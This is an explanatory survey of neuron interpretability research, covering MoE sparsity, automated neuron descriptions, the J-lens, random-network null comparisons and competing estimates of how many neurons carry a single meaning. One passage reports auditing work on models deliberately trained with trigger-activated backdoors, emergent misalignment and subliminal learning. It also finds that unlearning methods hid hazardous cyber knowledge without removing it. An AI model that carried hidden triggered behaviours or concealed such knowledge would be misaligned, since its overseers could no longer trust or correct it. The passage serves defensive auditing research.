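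The share of neurons matters for deciding whether activations are sparse. The number of neurons matters more to someone who wants to read everything a model computes on a token, and nobody can read 286,000 neurons. Arora and colleagues' much smaller circuits are compatible with this because they explain only a single contrast between two verbs. Keeping the rise in loss small requires the scores of all likely tokens to stay about the same.

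inneratom-ai also question the figure of 92.2%, because Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert untouched. If we count its neurons too, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. This matches a shared expert with 512 neurons, since $(320 + 512)/(4{,}096 + 512)$ is 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same loss. The correction is substantial, but 88% of the active neurons could still be set to zero on a given token.

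The router may also make neurons in experts look unusually selective, meaning that their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens. Researchers usually measure selectivity only on the tokens that the router sends to the expert. If an expert received only numbers, any neuron in it would look like a number detector. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's grouping of the tokens with groups from k-means clustering. The neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their selectivity came from sorting the tokens beforehand. inneratom-ai hasn't tested this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

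### Modes and descriptions

Tigges and colleagues also examined whether a neuron does the same thing each time it fires strongly. For each firing, they traced which earlier components drove the neuron and which later ones used its output. They grouped firings with similar connections into "modes". Firings on two passages about different subjects belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same part in both.

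Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect on the model. Others had several, and the researchers describe some neurons as genuinely polysemantic. One neuron, for example, has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. The result supports Cammarata's companion essay but depends on how similar two sets of connections must be to count as one mode.

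AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, and the researchers tested these descriptions in three ways. In the first, a model read a description and judged whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text, but if the neuron rarely fires, this accuracy would still mean many false alarms on ordinary text.

Another test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description. This undid 73% of the restorable damage from ablating the neuron, where restorable damage is the most the method could undo. For example, if ablation raised the loss by 0.010 and the method could undo at most 0.008 of that, a 73% recovery would lower the loss by about 0.0058. Like OpenAI's ablation score, this test is more demanding than correlation, but it covers only strong activations, which are the easiest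 to describe.

The agents also wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Choosing the text is an intervention, so this is causal evidence about what activates a neuron, but not about how the neuron affects the output.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that these results may depend on the texts. One purpose of interpretability is to anticipate how a model will behave in unfamiliar situations, so the post asks for tests on nonsense, jailbreaks and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes checking whether a neuron's description predicts behaviour better than simply reading the prompt does. The post has no experiments of its own, but earlier studies give reason for the concern, since the texts that activate a neuron can form different patterns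 in different datasets.

### Reading output vectors with the J-lens

Steering can reveal what an output vector does, but testing every neuron on many prompts is expensive. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates the effect without running the model again for each neuron. Anthropic researchers introduced it in 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They measured how a small change to the stream after layer $\ell$ changes the stream after the last layer, and averaged the result:

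$$J_\ell = E\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

The average covers 1,000 prompts, all positions $t$ in each prompt, and every position $t'$ from $t$ onwards, so $J_\ell$ includes effects on later tokens as well as on the next one. To interpret a neuron in layer $\ell$, the researcher multiplies its output vector $w_{\text{out}}$ by $J_\ell$ and then by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. The resulting scores, $W_U J_\ell w_{\text{out}}$, estimate which tokens the vector makes more or less likely. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix.

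The made-up neuron from the first section has the output vector (0.1, −0.2, 0.3). The logit lens gives "river" a score of 0.8, "water" 0.4, "door" 0 and "desert" −0.6. Suppose that, on average, later layers add twice the stream's third entry to its first. The vector then becomes (0.7, −0.2, 0.3). "Door", which seemed unaffected, now has the highest score at 1.2, followed by "water" at 1.0, "river" at 0.8 and "desert" at −1.2.

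Researchers can approximate a vector as a sum of a few tokens' directions instead of ranking tokens. The sum is often less repetitive, because a ranked list may contain several versions of the same word. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses both methods.

The J-lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model's layers. It also treats the later layers as one fixed linear map, although their effect depends on the text. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) derives how far the J-lens's averaged matrix can be from the best linear readout when the layers are nonlinear or the activations don't follow a bell curve.

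Anthropic's experiments suggest that the J-lens captures a small but influential part of the stream. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and name it, "Soccer" appeared in the J-lens before the answer. Swapping its direction for the "Rugby" direction made the model answer "Rugby". The researchers then split the vectors for many concepts into a part that 16 J-lens directions can express and a remainder. The first part had 6% to 7% of the variance, but swapping it brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

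However, the model could still write fluently and process its input when the J-lens part was suppressed. A neuron that tracks grammar, for example, may be important even if it has no readable J-lens output.

### What a neuron adds and whether it changes across layers

Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to reconsider three objections to studying neurons. The first is that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. They looked instead at what a neuron adds, and found that it added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. The "John" neuron, for example, adds the same name in unrelated contexts.

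A neuron can add one concept through its positive pole and an unrelated one through its negative pole, though never both at once, so the finding doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have one meaning. The count also depends on the J-lens, which could miss a second concept that doesn't correspond to a single token.

Another objection is that a direction's meaning may change from layer to layer. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. This seems to conflict with the need for a J-lens, which corrects for differences between a layer's coordinates and those of the output. Both can be true if most layers share a set of coordinates and the last few convert from those coordinates into predictions of the next token. The Anthropic paper on the J-lens found a similar shift from abstract concepts to the predicted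 token in the final layers.

The remaining objection is that facts are spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap agree that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, but they found that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a distributed fact can still be readable. The result also shows that ablating a single neuron is a weak test, because the model may still get a fact right without a neuron that contributes to it.

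### Detection, steering and auditing

If neurons have readable roles, researchers should be able to pick useful ones without training anything. In their second post, Shone and Dunlap used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to select neurons based on the passages that activate them, their automated descriptions and their J-lens output. They then used the neurons' activations to detect harmful text and the neurons' output vectors to steer open models.

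The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which is reasonable for a method that needs no labels. In steering, the output vectors worked about as well as trained methods. Detection depends only on what activates a neuron, while steering depends on what it adds, so the results support the descriptions of both.

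Shone and Dunlap also compared fine-tuned models with the originals, neuron by neuron. Their test models had problems that developers had deliberately trained into them. Some had backdoors, which are harmful behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off. Some showed emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Others showed subliminal learning, where a model picks up traits from another model's seemingly unrelated text.

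The comparison identified neurons behind the trained behaviours, and the fine-tuned models reused functions that these neurons already had. Descriptions of the original model's neurons can therefore help an auditor interpret the fine-tuned one. Shone and Dunlap used this to build auditing methods that find hidden behaviours from the weights, without first finding the prompt that triggers them. The comparison requires access to the original model, and it would miss a behaviour that arose during the original training.

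They applied the same comparison to models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. The methods whose effects generalised seemed to work much like a backdoor triggered by hazardous questions.

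## Checks against random networks and random directions

A description can fit a neuron well even if the network has learned nothing. An untrained model has random weights, but it looks up the same vector for a token every time, so a neuron in its first MLP layer gets a similar input sum on every occurrence of that token. Across a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, these sums roughly follow a bell curve, and the highest is more than four standard deviations above the average. If the token with the highest sum is "harbour", nearly all the neuron's top texts will contain "harbour", and a reader will probably conclude that the neuron detects this word.

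A null comparison guards against this mistake by applying the same method to something that can't contain learned meaning, such as a network with random weights. If the results are just as good there, good results on a trained network don't show that it has meaningful parts. The comparison can also show which measurements are informative. For example, the untrained "harbour" neuron has positive input sums on about half of all tokens, whereas a trained word detector is inactive on almost everything except its word.

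### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this check to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rewrite activations as sums of a few learned features. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs on the residual stream of five versions of each:

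- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before training
- a model with random numbers in every weight matrix, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights
- a similar model that keeps the trained embedding and unembedding matrices
- a control, which is the trained model with a new random vector in place of every token's embedding, so that a token never has the same vector twice

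A Llama model with 70 billion parameters described 100 features from each SAE. The researchers scored the descriptions mainly by fuzzing, in which a language model judges whether marked tokens fit a description.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The SAEs also reconstructed the randomised versions' activations about as well as the trained version's. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones. Bricken and colleagues also found that such scores separated trained from random one-layer models, so the separation seems to shrink as models get larger.

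Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. A feature that activates on only one token has zero entropy. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models. It was usually lower in the randomised models and did not rise in the same way, so many of their features responded to just one or a few tokens. Such features are easy to describe, which may be why they scored so well. The entropy measure is preliminary, but it showed a difference between trained and randomised models that the description scores did not.

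Heap and colleagues suggest two explanations for why SAEs work on random networks. One is that text already has the structure that SAEs look for, and random layers preserve it. Suppose a token's vector is $x = Dz$, where $z$ lists the strengths of many concepts, most of them zero, and the columns of $D$ are the concepts' directions. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The strengths in $z$ are unchanged, and only the directions are new.

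The other explanation is that random networks create or amplify sparse structure. The researchers passed artificial data through a random two-layer MLP and trained SAEs on the outputs. The outputs were almost as easy to reconstruct from a few features when the inputs were plain noise as when the inputs had sparse structure. The researchers leave open which explanation matters more. Structure created from noise could explain good reconstructions, but it poorly explains accurate descriptions because it would have no connection to the text. The control supports this, since its descriptions failed when tokens no longer had consistent vectors.

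The result may not apply to other kinds of data. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess models in which SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They tested SAE features rather than MLP neurons, and they don't conclude that SAEs learn nothing from trained language models.

### Searching 300,000 neurons for one concept

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using a standard analysis, they found places in the salmon's brain whose signals seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. They had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

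Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, produced a similar result with a randomly initialised BERT. They averaged its activations over each of 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for directions that correlated with whether the review was positive. Some correlations had a p-value below 0.05, meaning that a correlation at least that strong would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no real connection. The researchers expected these correlations to disappear after a correction for multiple comparisons.

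Suppose a researcher tests 300,000 neurons, about as many as GPT-2 XL has, for a connection with legal text and keeps those with a p-value below 0.001. Even if no neuron has any connection, about $300{,}000 \times 0.001 = 300$ will pass by chance. The best of them will have a p-value of around 0.000003, which would look very convincing in a report about that neuron alone.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here the new threshold is $0.05/300{,}000$, or about 0.00000017, which keeps the probability of even one chance hit below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th value is at most $0.05k/300{,}000$. The researcher keeps the first $k$ neurons, and on average at most about 5% of them should be chance hits. A third option is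 to repeat the test on a held-out dataset and keep only the neurons that pass again.

The table compares these methods, assuming that 200 neurons really are connected with legal text and that each has a 90% chance of passing the 0.001 threshold on one dataset. The numbers are expected values for one-sided tests.

| Method | Real neurons found | Chance hits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 threshold, one dataset | 180 | 300 |
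| 0.001 threshold, passed again on held-out data | 162 | 0.3 |
| Bonferroni, one dataset | 46 | 0.05 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, one dataset | 122 | 6 |
| Bonferroni, both datasets combined | 172 | 0.05 |

Without a remedy, most neurons on the list are there by chance. Checking the list against held-out data removes nearly all the chance hits and few of the real ones, but it requires twice as much text. With that much text, combining the datasets and using a Bonferroni correction works slightly better. However, a held-out dataset from a different source can also reveal patterns that change with the dataset, which Bonferroni's stricter threshold can't do.

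All these figures assume that tokens are independent, but tokens from the same document tend to resemble one another. Suppose each document has 500 tokens, and any two tokens in it have a correlation of 0.1 in the neuron's activation and 0.2 in the label. The variance of the estimated connection is then larger than the researcher thinks by a factor of about

$$1 + 499 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 \approx 11$$

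The true standard error is 3.3 times the assumed one, so about 18% of unconnected neurons pass the 0.001 threshold instead of 0.1%. This produces more than 50,000 chance hits, and about 9,000 of them would pass again on held-out data with the same flaw. The researcher can avoid this by shuffling the labels between whole documents many times and counting how often a shuffled result is at least as strong as the real one.

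A low p-value also doesn't show that a connection is strong. With 20 million independent tokens, a correlation of 0.001 between a neuron's activation and legal text is 4.5 standard errors from zero. This easily passes the p < 0.001 threshold, but the neuron is useless for identifying legal text.

### Comparing a trained network with randomised ones

Corrections don't help when an effect is real but does not come from training. In the same untrained BERT, a probe could predict sentiment to some extent, probably because words such as "awful" have consistent vectors even in a random network. Méloux and colleagues therefore propose comparing the trained network with randomised copies instead of with guessing. The researcher applies the method to $B$ randomised networks and computes

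$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of randomised networks that score at least as high}}{B+1}$$

If three of 100 randomised networks match or beat the trained one, the p-value is 4/101, or 0.04. With 20 networks, the lowest possible p-value is 0.048. Testing 300,000 neurons separately with a Bonferroni correction would take about six million networks. But 20 randomised copies contain six million neurons, so a researcher could compare each trained neuron with all of them if the random neurons are similar enough to pool.

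Méloux and colleagues ran the test on three kinds of probe, using 100 randomised networks for each. The sentiment probe did better than guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but at no layer could its results be distinguished from those on the randomised models. The part-of-speech probe's results could be distinguished from the randomised ones only at the middle layers. The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from activations in Pythia-160M. The token embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance, and passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%. The trained model did slightly better than the randomised ones, and by the final layers the difference was clearly significant.

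The sentiment result means that accuracy above guessing was not evidence of learning. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, because its advantage over the randomised models grew in the later layers, but a test on 1,000 sentences may be too small to confirm that advantage.

The choice of null also matters, because each one tests something different. Shuffling the labels tests whether they are related to the activations at all. Randomising every layer except the embeddings tests whether the trained layers add anything to what the embeddings already contain. Comparing against a partially trained model can show whether later training made a difference.

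### When several explanations fit equally well

An explanation can pass a null comparison and still be only one of several that fit. Méloux and colleagues treat an explanation as a simple model that predicts the answers to a chosen set of questions about the network, such as what it will output if we switch off a certain neuron. They measure the average error over those questions:

$$L(e) = E_q\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ \text{answer predicted by } e)\big]$$

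Here $D$ measures how far apart two answers are. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one candidate has the lowest error. Otherwise we cannot tell from the data which of the tied candidates is right, and more data of the same kind won't help.

Descriptions based on top texts often have this problem, as in the earlier example of a neuron for "2000" whose description also included "2001". Testing the neuron on "2001" would show whether "2001" belongs in the description.

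Interventions can leave the same ambiguity. In an example from Méloux and colleagues, two components, A and B, each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the network outputs 1 if either component is 1. Either component alone reproduces the network's behaviour when we switch off the other. We could therefore explain the behaviour by A alone, B alone, or both together. Preferring the smallest explanation doesn't help us choose between A and B because they are equally small. The table shows what happens when we force one component to 1.

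| Explanation | Normal output | Output with A forced to 1 | Output with B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A matters | Correct | Correct | Wrong if the input is 0 |
| Only B matters | Correct | Wrong if the input is 0 | Correct |
| Both matter | Correct | Correct | Correct |

Only the last explanation passes every test. In a large network, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting all the explanations that remain instead of picking one. They don't ask this of exploratory work, so a researcher who reads the texts that most activate a neuron only to get ideas doesn't need a null comparison until they make claims based on those ideas.

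### Random directions in the same layer

A random network tests whether training matters. To test whether neurons matter, researchers keep the trained network and compare its neurons with random directions. They draw a vector $r$ with one random entry per neuron, scale it to length 1, and treat $r \cdot a$, a random mixture of the layer's activations $a$, as if it were a neuron's activation. If these mixtures are as easy to describe as neurons, the layer may still contain meaningful information, but its neurons are not a special way of dividing it up.

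Szegedy and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, made this comparison in a network that recognises handwritten digits. The images with the highest values on a single unit shared visible properties, such as a stroke in the same place, and so did the images with the highest values along a random direction. They concluded that units were no better than random directions for studying the layer. Bolukbasi and colleagues likewise found no advantage for neurons in their annotation study of BERT.

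In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) found the opposite in AlexNet, an image network they had trained to recognise scenes. They counted how many different visual concepts had a matching unit in its last convolutional layer. A random rotation, which replaces all the units with random directions, reduced the count by 80%, and smaller rotations reduced it by less. A rotation preserves all the information in the layer, so the drop shows that many concepts lined up with individual units.

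The studies used different networks, but the way they scored the directions may also explain the disagreement. In a hypothetical layer of 1,000 perfectly clean neurons, each neuron responds to one of 1,000 equally common concepts. Each text contains exactly one concept, and the neuron for that concept has an activation of 10 while the others stay at 0. The value of a random direction on a text is then 10 times the direction's entry for the active neuron. The direction's highest values all come from texts about the concept whose neuron has the largest entry, so its top texts look as consistent as a neuron's.

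Across all texts, though, the random direction's correlation with that concept equals the direction's largest entry, typically about $3.2/\sqrt{1{,}000}$, or 0.10, while a neuron's correlation with its concept is 1. Comparing only top examples could therefore show no difference even if every neuron had a single meaning. Real activations vary more, which would mix several concepts into the random direction's list, but a reader could still find a pattern among ten sentences. A fair comparison has to include lower activations and texts without the concept.

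Equal scores for neurons and random directions are also not evidence of superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that rotating perpendicular features away from the neurons' axes makes the neurons polysemantic, even if there are no more features than neurons.

Korznikov and colleagues extended the random-direction baseline to whole SAEs, mainly on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B. In one version, they fixed the features' output directions at random values and trained the rest. In another, they fixed the encoder's directions, which largely determine when each feature activates. In a "soft-frozen" version, they let the output directions move but kept their cosine similarity with their random starting points at 0.8 or higher.

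| Measure | Random baseline | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The small differences mean that high scores on these measures don't establish that an SAE has found the model's own features. But the soft-frozen features aren't fully random, because training can still change their directions substantially. The stream has 2,304 entries, so two random directions have a typical cosine similarity of only about 0.02. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with almost any other direction. When only the output directions are fixed, the encoder can also still learn when a feature should activate, which is what a description has to predict. The version with a fixed encoder is the cleanest test of whether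 random activation patterns can be as easy to describe as learned ones.

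## Why estimates of single-meaning neurons disagree

Estimates of how many neurons have a single meaning range from under 2% to about 90%. The low figure comes from OpenAI's 2023 project on GPT-2 XL, and the high one from Cammarata's October 2026 essay, whose main language model example is the open model Qwen3-32B. Cammarata also started the OpenAI project, so the two figures don't come from rival groups. The table includes both figures and three other results.

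| Source | Units | Activations examined | Judge | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 XL neurons | Top and random passages | GPT-4 | The project's most generous measure | About 1.7% |
| Elhage and colleagues, 2022 | Neurons in ordinary models with 1 to 40 layers | Strongest only | People, in one to two minutes | One rule fits 80% of the strongest activations | About 35% |
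| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | Neurons in a one-layer model | Whole range | One person | Rating from 0 to 14 | Median of 0 |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B poles | Mainly strong | Automated tools, with closer reading of some cases | One main job, related offshoots allowed | About 90% |
| Shone and Dunlap, 2026 | What neurons add to the stream | Sampled cases | J-lens and tests on the model | Two unrelated concepts added at once | 1% of cases or fewer |

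Sampling error is far too small to explain the range. Even if the 90% came from only 100 poles, its 95% interval would run from about 83% to 94%. But no method in the table was applied to both an old and a new model, so the table doesn't show whether neurons became clearer or the standard became easier to meet.

### What the 90% refers to

Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

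The 90% is a share of poles, not neurons. If 10% of poles fail the test, both poles pass in 80% to 90% of neurons, depending on how often both poles of a neuron fail. Many of the neurons that pass may still have two meanings, because the poles of a gated neuron can respond to unrelated things. If the two poles were related in half of these neurons, only 40% to 45% of all neurons would have a single meaning. GPT-2 XL neurons use GELU and have only one strong pole, so counting poles instead of neurons barely affects the older figure.

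Cammarata presents the essay as an informal working hypothesis and the audits as preliminary. The percentages depend on how strong an activation must be to count, on the layer, and on what counts as one job. Closely related idioms in two languages, for example, could count as one job or two. In the small sets the researchers studied more closely, about 97% of poles were not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations counted. This criterion is easier to meet than having a single job, since a pole with two related jobs also passes. The essay reports similar results for mixture-of-experts models and for models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. Cammarata removed the overall number from a draft but restored it because early reviewers felt unanchored without one.

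Some researchers were unconvinced. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be right, because knowing when one neuron fires doesn't explain how hundreds of thousands of them together produce an answer. In late November 2026, inneratom-ai announced a labelling study to test the 90% figure.

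### Meanings that grow from one another

Cammarata attributes most apparent mixtures of meanings to "recursive generalization". A neuron starts with one meaning, extends to a neighbouring one during training, and may then extend again. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training would find two seemingly unrelated patterns.

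In the Chinese trade press, Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* describes a longer chain, which starts with rapeseed flowers, extends to other yellow things, round shapes and dogs in flower fields, and eventually reaches green broccoli. Such chains make the idea hard to refute by looking only at a trained neuron, because enough steps can connect almost any two things. The order in which meanings appear during training is better evidence, because an offshoot should appear after the meaning it grew from. Cammarata reports that this has held in every case examined so far. A count over randomly chosen neurons would be more convincing, since a researcher can pick examples that fit.

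Much of the essay re-examines InceptionV1, the image model with the neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts. Researchers had interpreted that neuron partly through feature visualisation, in which a program adjusts an image until it activates the neuron as strongly as possible. As Leiphone explains, the training set has so many pictures of cats and dogs that the program tended to add whiskers and fur whatever the neuron detected. Cammarata's team kept the program closer to the way real images activate the neuron, and looked at what suppresses it. They concluded that the neuron detects V shapes, including the pointed face of a fox, jets of flame and the spray from a fireboat, and that round shapes suppress it.

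Flames and water jets are a useful check because they are neither cats nor cars. But people are good at finding something in common between a few pictures after the fact. Annotators found patterns even in random directions of BERT. A stricter test is whether the neuron responds to most V shapes in a random sample of images and to little else.

Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that introduced superposition to the field. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found that a car detector in InceptionV1 fed into neurons that seemed to detect dogs. They thought the network was storing "car" in this unrelated group of neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron does so. The supposed dog neurons respond to objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides, whether dogs or cars. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit with the structure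 that superposition would require.

Researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. Cammarata trained versions of the same size on the same data, but with later architectural improvements that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. In these versions, 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Better tools can't account for the whole difference, because retraining the original architecture still produced deep layers that were hard to interpret. The least readable neurons in those layers responded to several closely related meanings.

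The improved networks stayed generally readable across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller networks had neurons for broader concepts. For example, one neuron covered many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for particular kinds. A harsher test cut one early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. InceptionV1 has no residual stream, so information couldn't bypass that layer. The ten neurons were still readable, and one of them covered curves and rings that ten detectors had previously divided by angle.

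This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons doesn't always produce arbitrary mixtures. It is weaker evidence against superposition in general, because superposition works best for rare concepts, and curves are common in photographs. A fairer test would use a layer that has too few neurons and has to distinguish thousands of rare objects.

### What superposition explains

A small calculation shows why rarity matters. Suppose a network has to pass information about two concepts through a single number. Each concept is independently present with probability $p$ and has strength 1 when present. If the network uses the number only for concept A and always predicts the average, $p$, for concept B, its expected squared error is $p(1-p)$.

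Alternatively, it could represent A as +1 and B as −1, and recover each with a ReLU. This is exact unless both are present. In that case they cancel, and the squared error is 2, so the expected error is $2p^2$. Sharing is better when

$$2p^2 < p(1-p), \qquad \text{that is, when } p < \tfrac{1}{3}$$

If each concept is present 1% of the time, sharing lowers the error from 0.0099 to 0.0002. The concepts don't have to be related.

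In 2022, researchers trained small artificial networks, or toy models, on problems of this kind. The networks represented only the most important concepts when concepts were common. When concepts were rare, they represented more concepts than they had dimensions, in regular arrangements such as opposite pairs and triangles. Ordinary training can therefore produce superposition. But the concepts in the main experiments were unrelated random numbers, so the networks had nothing to generalize across. These experiments could not have revealed recursive generalization even if it is the usual cause in real models.

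Some observations of real networks fit superposition well, and Cammarata's account also has to explain them. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* reports that 92% of a sparse autoencoder's features were spread over many neurons. Its kurtosis measurements also showed that the features were not spread like random directions, so the neuron axes were still special. Cammarata could reply that a broad concept involves many related neurons, or that the autoencoder's training objective determines the spread. Neither reply is enough without checking whether the neurons in each feature have related meanings.

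Evidence for additional concepts also comes from InceptionV1. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on 5 billion activation vectors from the model's early layers. Neurons in these layers detect curves at various angles, with gaps between them. The autoencoders found more curve detectors that filled gaps, and also split some polysemantic neurons into clearer parts. The extra curve detectors need not be due to superposition. A curve halfway between two neighbouring neurons' preferred angles should activate both moderately, which is an ordinary combination of related detectors. The split neurons are harder for Cammarata's account to explain, unless their parts also turn out to be related. Leiphone reports that Cammarata got the opposite result, with autoencoder features several times broader than the neurons. The size of the autoencoder may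 matter, since a small one tends to find broad features.

In another case, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* found neurons that each responded to many unrelated phrases but together identified "social security". The other phrases might be offshoots of recursive generalization, but checking this would require tracing the neurons' responses through training.

Single-meaning neurons and superposition can also coexist, as Elhage and colleagues suspected they did in their SoLU models. An audit of strong activations would find the single-meaning neurons but miss concepts spread over many neurons as small activations. Tigges and colleagues set the weak expert activations in one model to zero, and the loss rose only slightly, which limits how much such concepts can matter in that model. The result doesn't rule them out, since rare concepts contribute little to an average loss.

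Part of the apparent evidence for superposition may come from words with several meanings. A neuron that fires on every "bank" may just detect the word, but it looks polysemantic if we count rivers and finance as separate concepts. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) measured the share of MLP neurons that distinguish between the senses of a word. The share was under 1% in every layer of the 12-layer models, and under 2% with a looser threshold. Measures of superposition will therefore overestimate it if they count a neuron that responds to several senses of one word as representing unrelated concepts.

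A comment under *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* adds an explanation that doesn't depend on either account. A neuron may represent a single concept that people don't recognise. For example, someone who hasn't studied thermodynamics might not recognise a neuron that tracks entropy. If the V-shape interpretation is right, the cat-and-car neuron is a mild example of this.

### How one neuron's label changes

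One of Cammarata's examples is a neuron in a language model that responds to the Titanic. It responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines and other technology of the period. It also fires in some places that seemed unrelated until the researchers noticed that the next word was often "boat". The automated tool had missed this because it used only the text before each activation.

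The essay gives no counts, so suppose the neuron fires 1,000 times, with 100 strong activations averaging 8 and 900 weak ones averaging 1.

| Kind of text | Strong firings | Weak firings |
|---|---|---|
| The Titanic | 92 | 180 |
| Other voyages | 4 | 360 |
| Steam-age technology | 1 | 200 |
| Places where "boat" comes next | 3 | 160 |

We can now ask how much of the neuron's activity different labels cover.

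| Label | Strong firings | All firings | All firings, weighted by activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Titanic" | 92% | 27% | 54% |
| "Voyages and steam-age technology" | 97% | 84% | 89% |

Suppose a neuron counts as single-meaning if one label covers at least 80% of its activity. The label "the Titanic" passes when only strong firings are counted but fails when all firings are counted. The broader label passes on every measure. A researcher can therefore classify the same neuron either way, depending on which firings they count and how broad a label they use. But the broader label is probably less precise, since the neuron is unlikely to fire on most text about voyages and steam engines.

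There is no single correct way to decide what counts as one concept. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to cats and dogs, which has one meaning if the concept is mammals and two if the concepts are species. The study therefore avoids a fixed definition and compares groups of neurons using proxies such as kurtosis. It predicts that, as models get larger, neurons with counterparts in other models become more selective than the remaining neurons do. If so, an estimate also depends on the model's size and which neurons the researcher samples.

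If the Titanic neuron also had a negative pole that responded to recipes, an audit by pole would count two successes, while an audit by neuron would count one polysemantic neuron. Labelling by output would give a different result again if the neuron promoted "boat" in all four kinds of text, because one word would then describe its effect on the prediction despite its varied inputs. Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron is a real example. Their figure of 1% and Cammarata's 90% therefore measure different things, and agreement between them doesn't confirm either one.

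Estimates also depend on who judges the neuron. A person with two minutes might write "the Titanic" and stop, while a language model might write "historical events". *DUNE* (2026) avoids written labels in one of its tests by having a language model pick out a non-matching passage placed among four that activate the same unit. This tests whether the passages belong together, even if nobody can name what they share. *DUNE* also splits units into parts by grouping the inputs that activate them, and leaves some units whole because their inputs form only one group. Its units are entries of the MLP layer's output, not hidden neurons, so its results don't directly estimate how many neurons have a single meaning.

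A better judge doesn't seem to explain most of the rise from 1.7% to 90%. Chen repeated the GPT-2 XL simulations with a newer model, and the average score rose only slightly, although better descriptions might have raised it further. The InceptionV1 results suggest that architecture can make a large difference, but they come from image models. To separate the causes in language models, researchers could run Cammarata's audit on GPT-2 XL, with the same criterion and range as for Qwen3-32B.

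### Clear on ordinary text, misleading on rare inputs

All the estimates in the opening table depend on the texts that the researchers used. This is why testingthewaters, in a November 2026 post, asked for tests on unusual inputs, where unexpected behaviour is most likely to appear. A neuron with a clear meaning on web pages may do something else on such inputs. The post suggests nonsense, jailbreaks, patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, "glitch tokens" (rare tokens that make models behave strangely), and documents that developers gave special weight in later training, such as system prompts.

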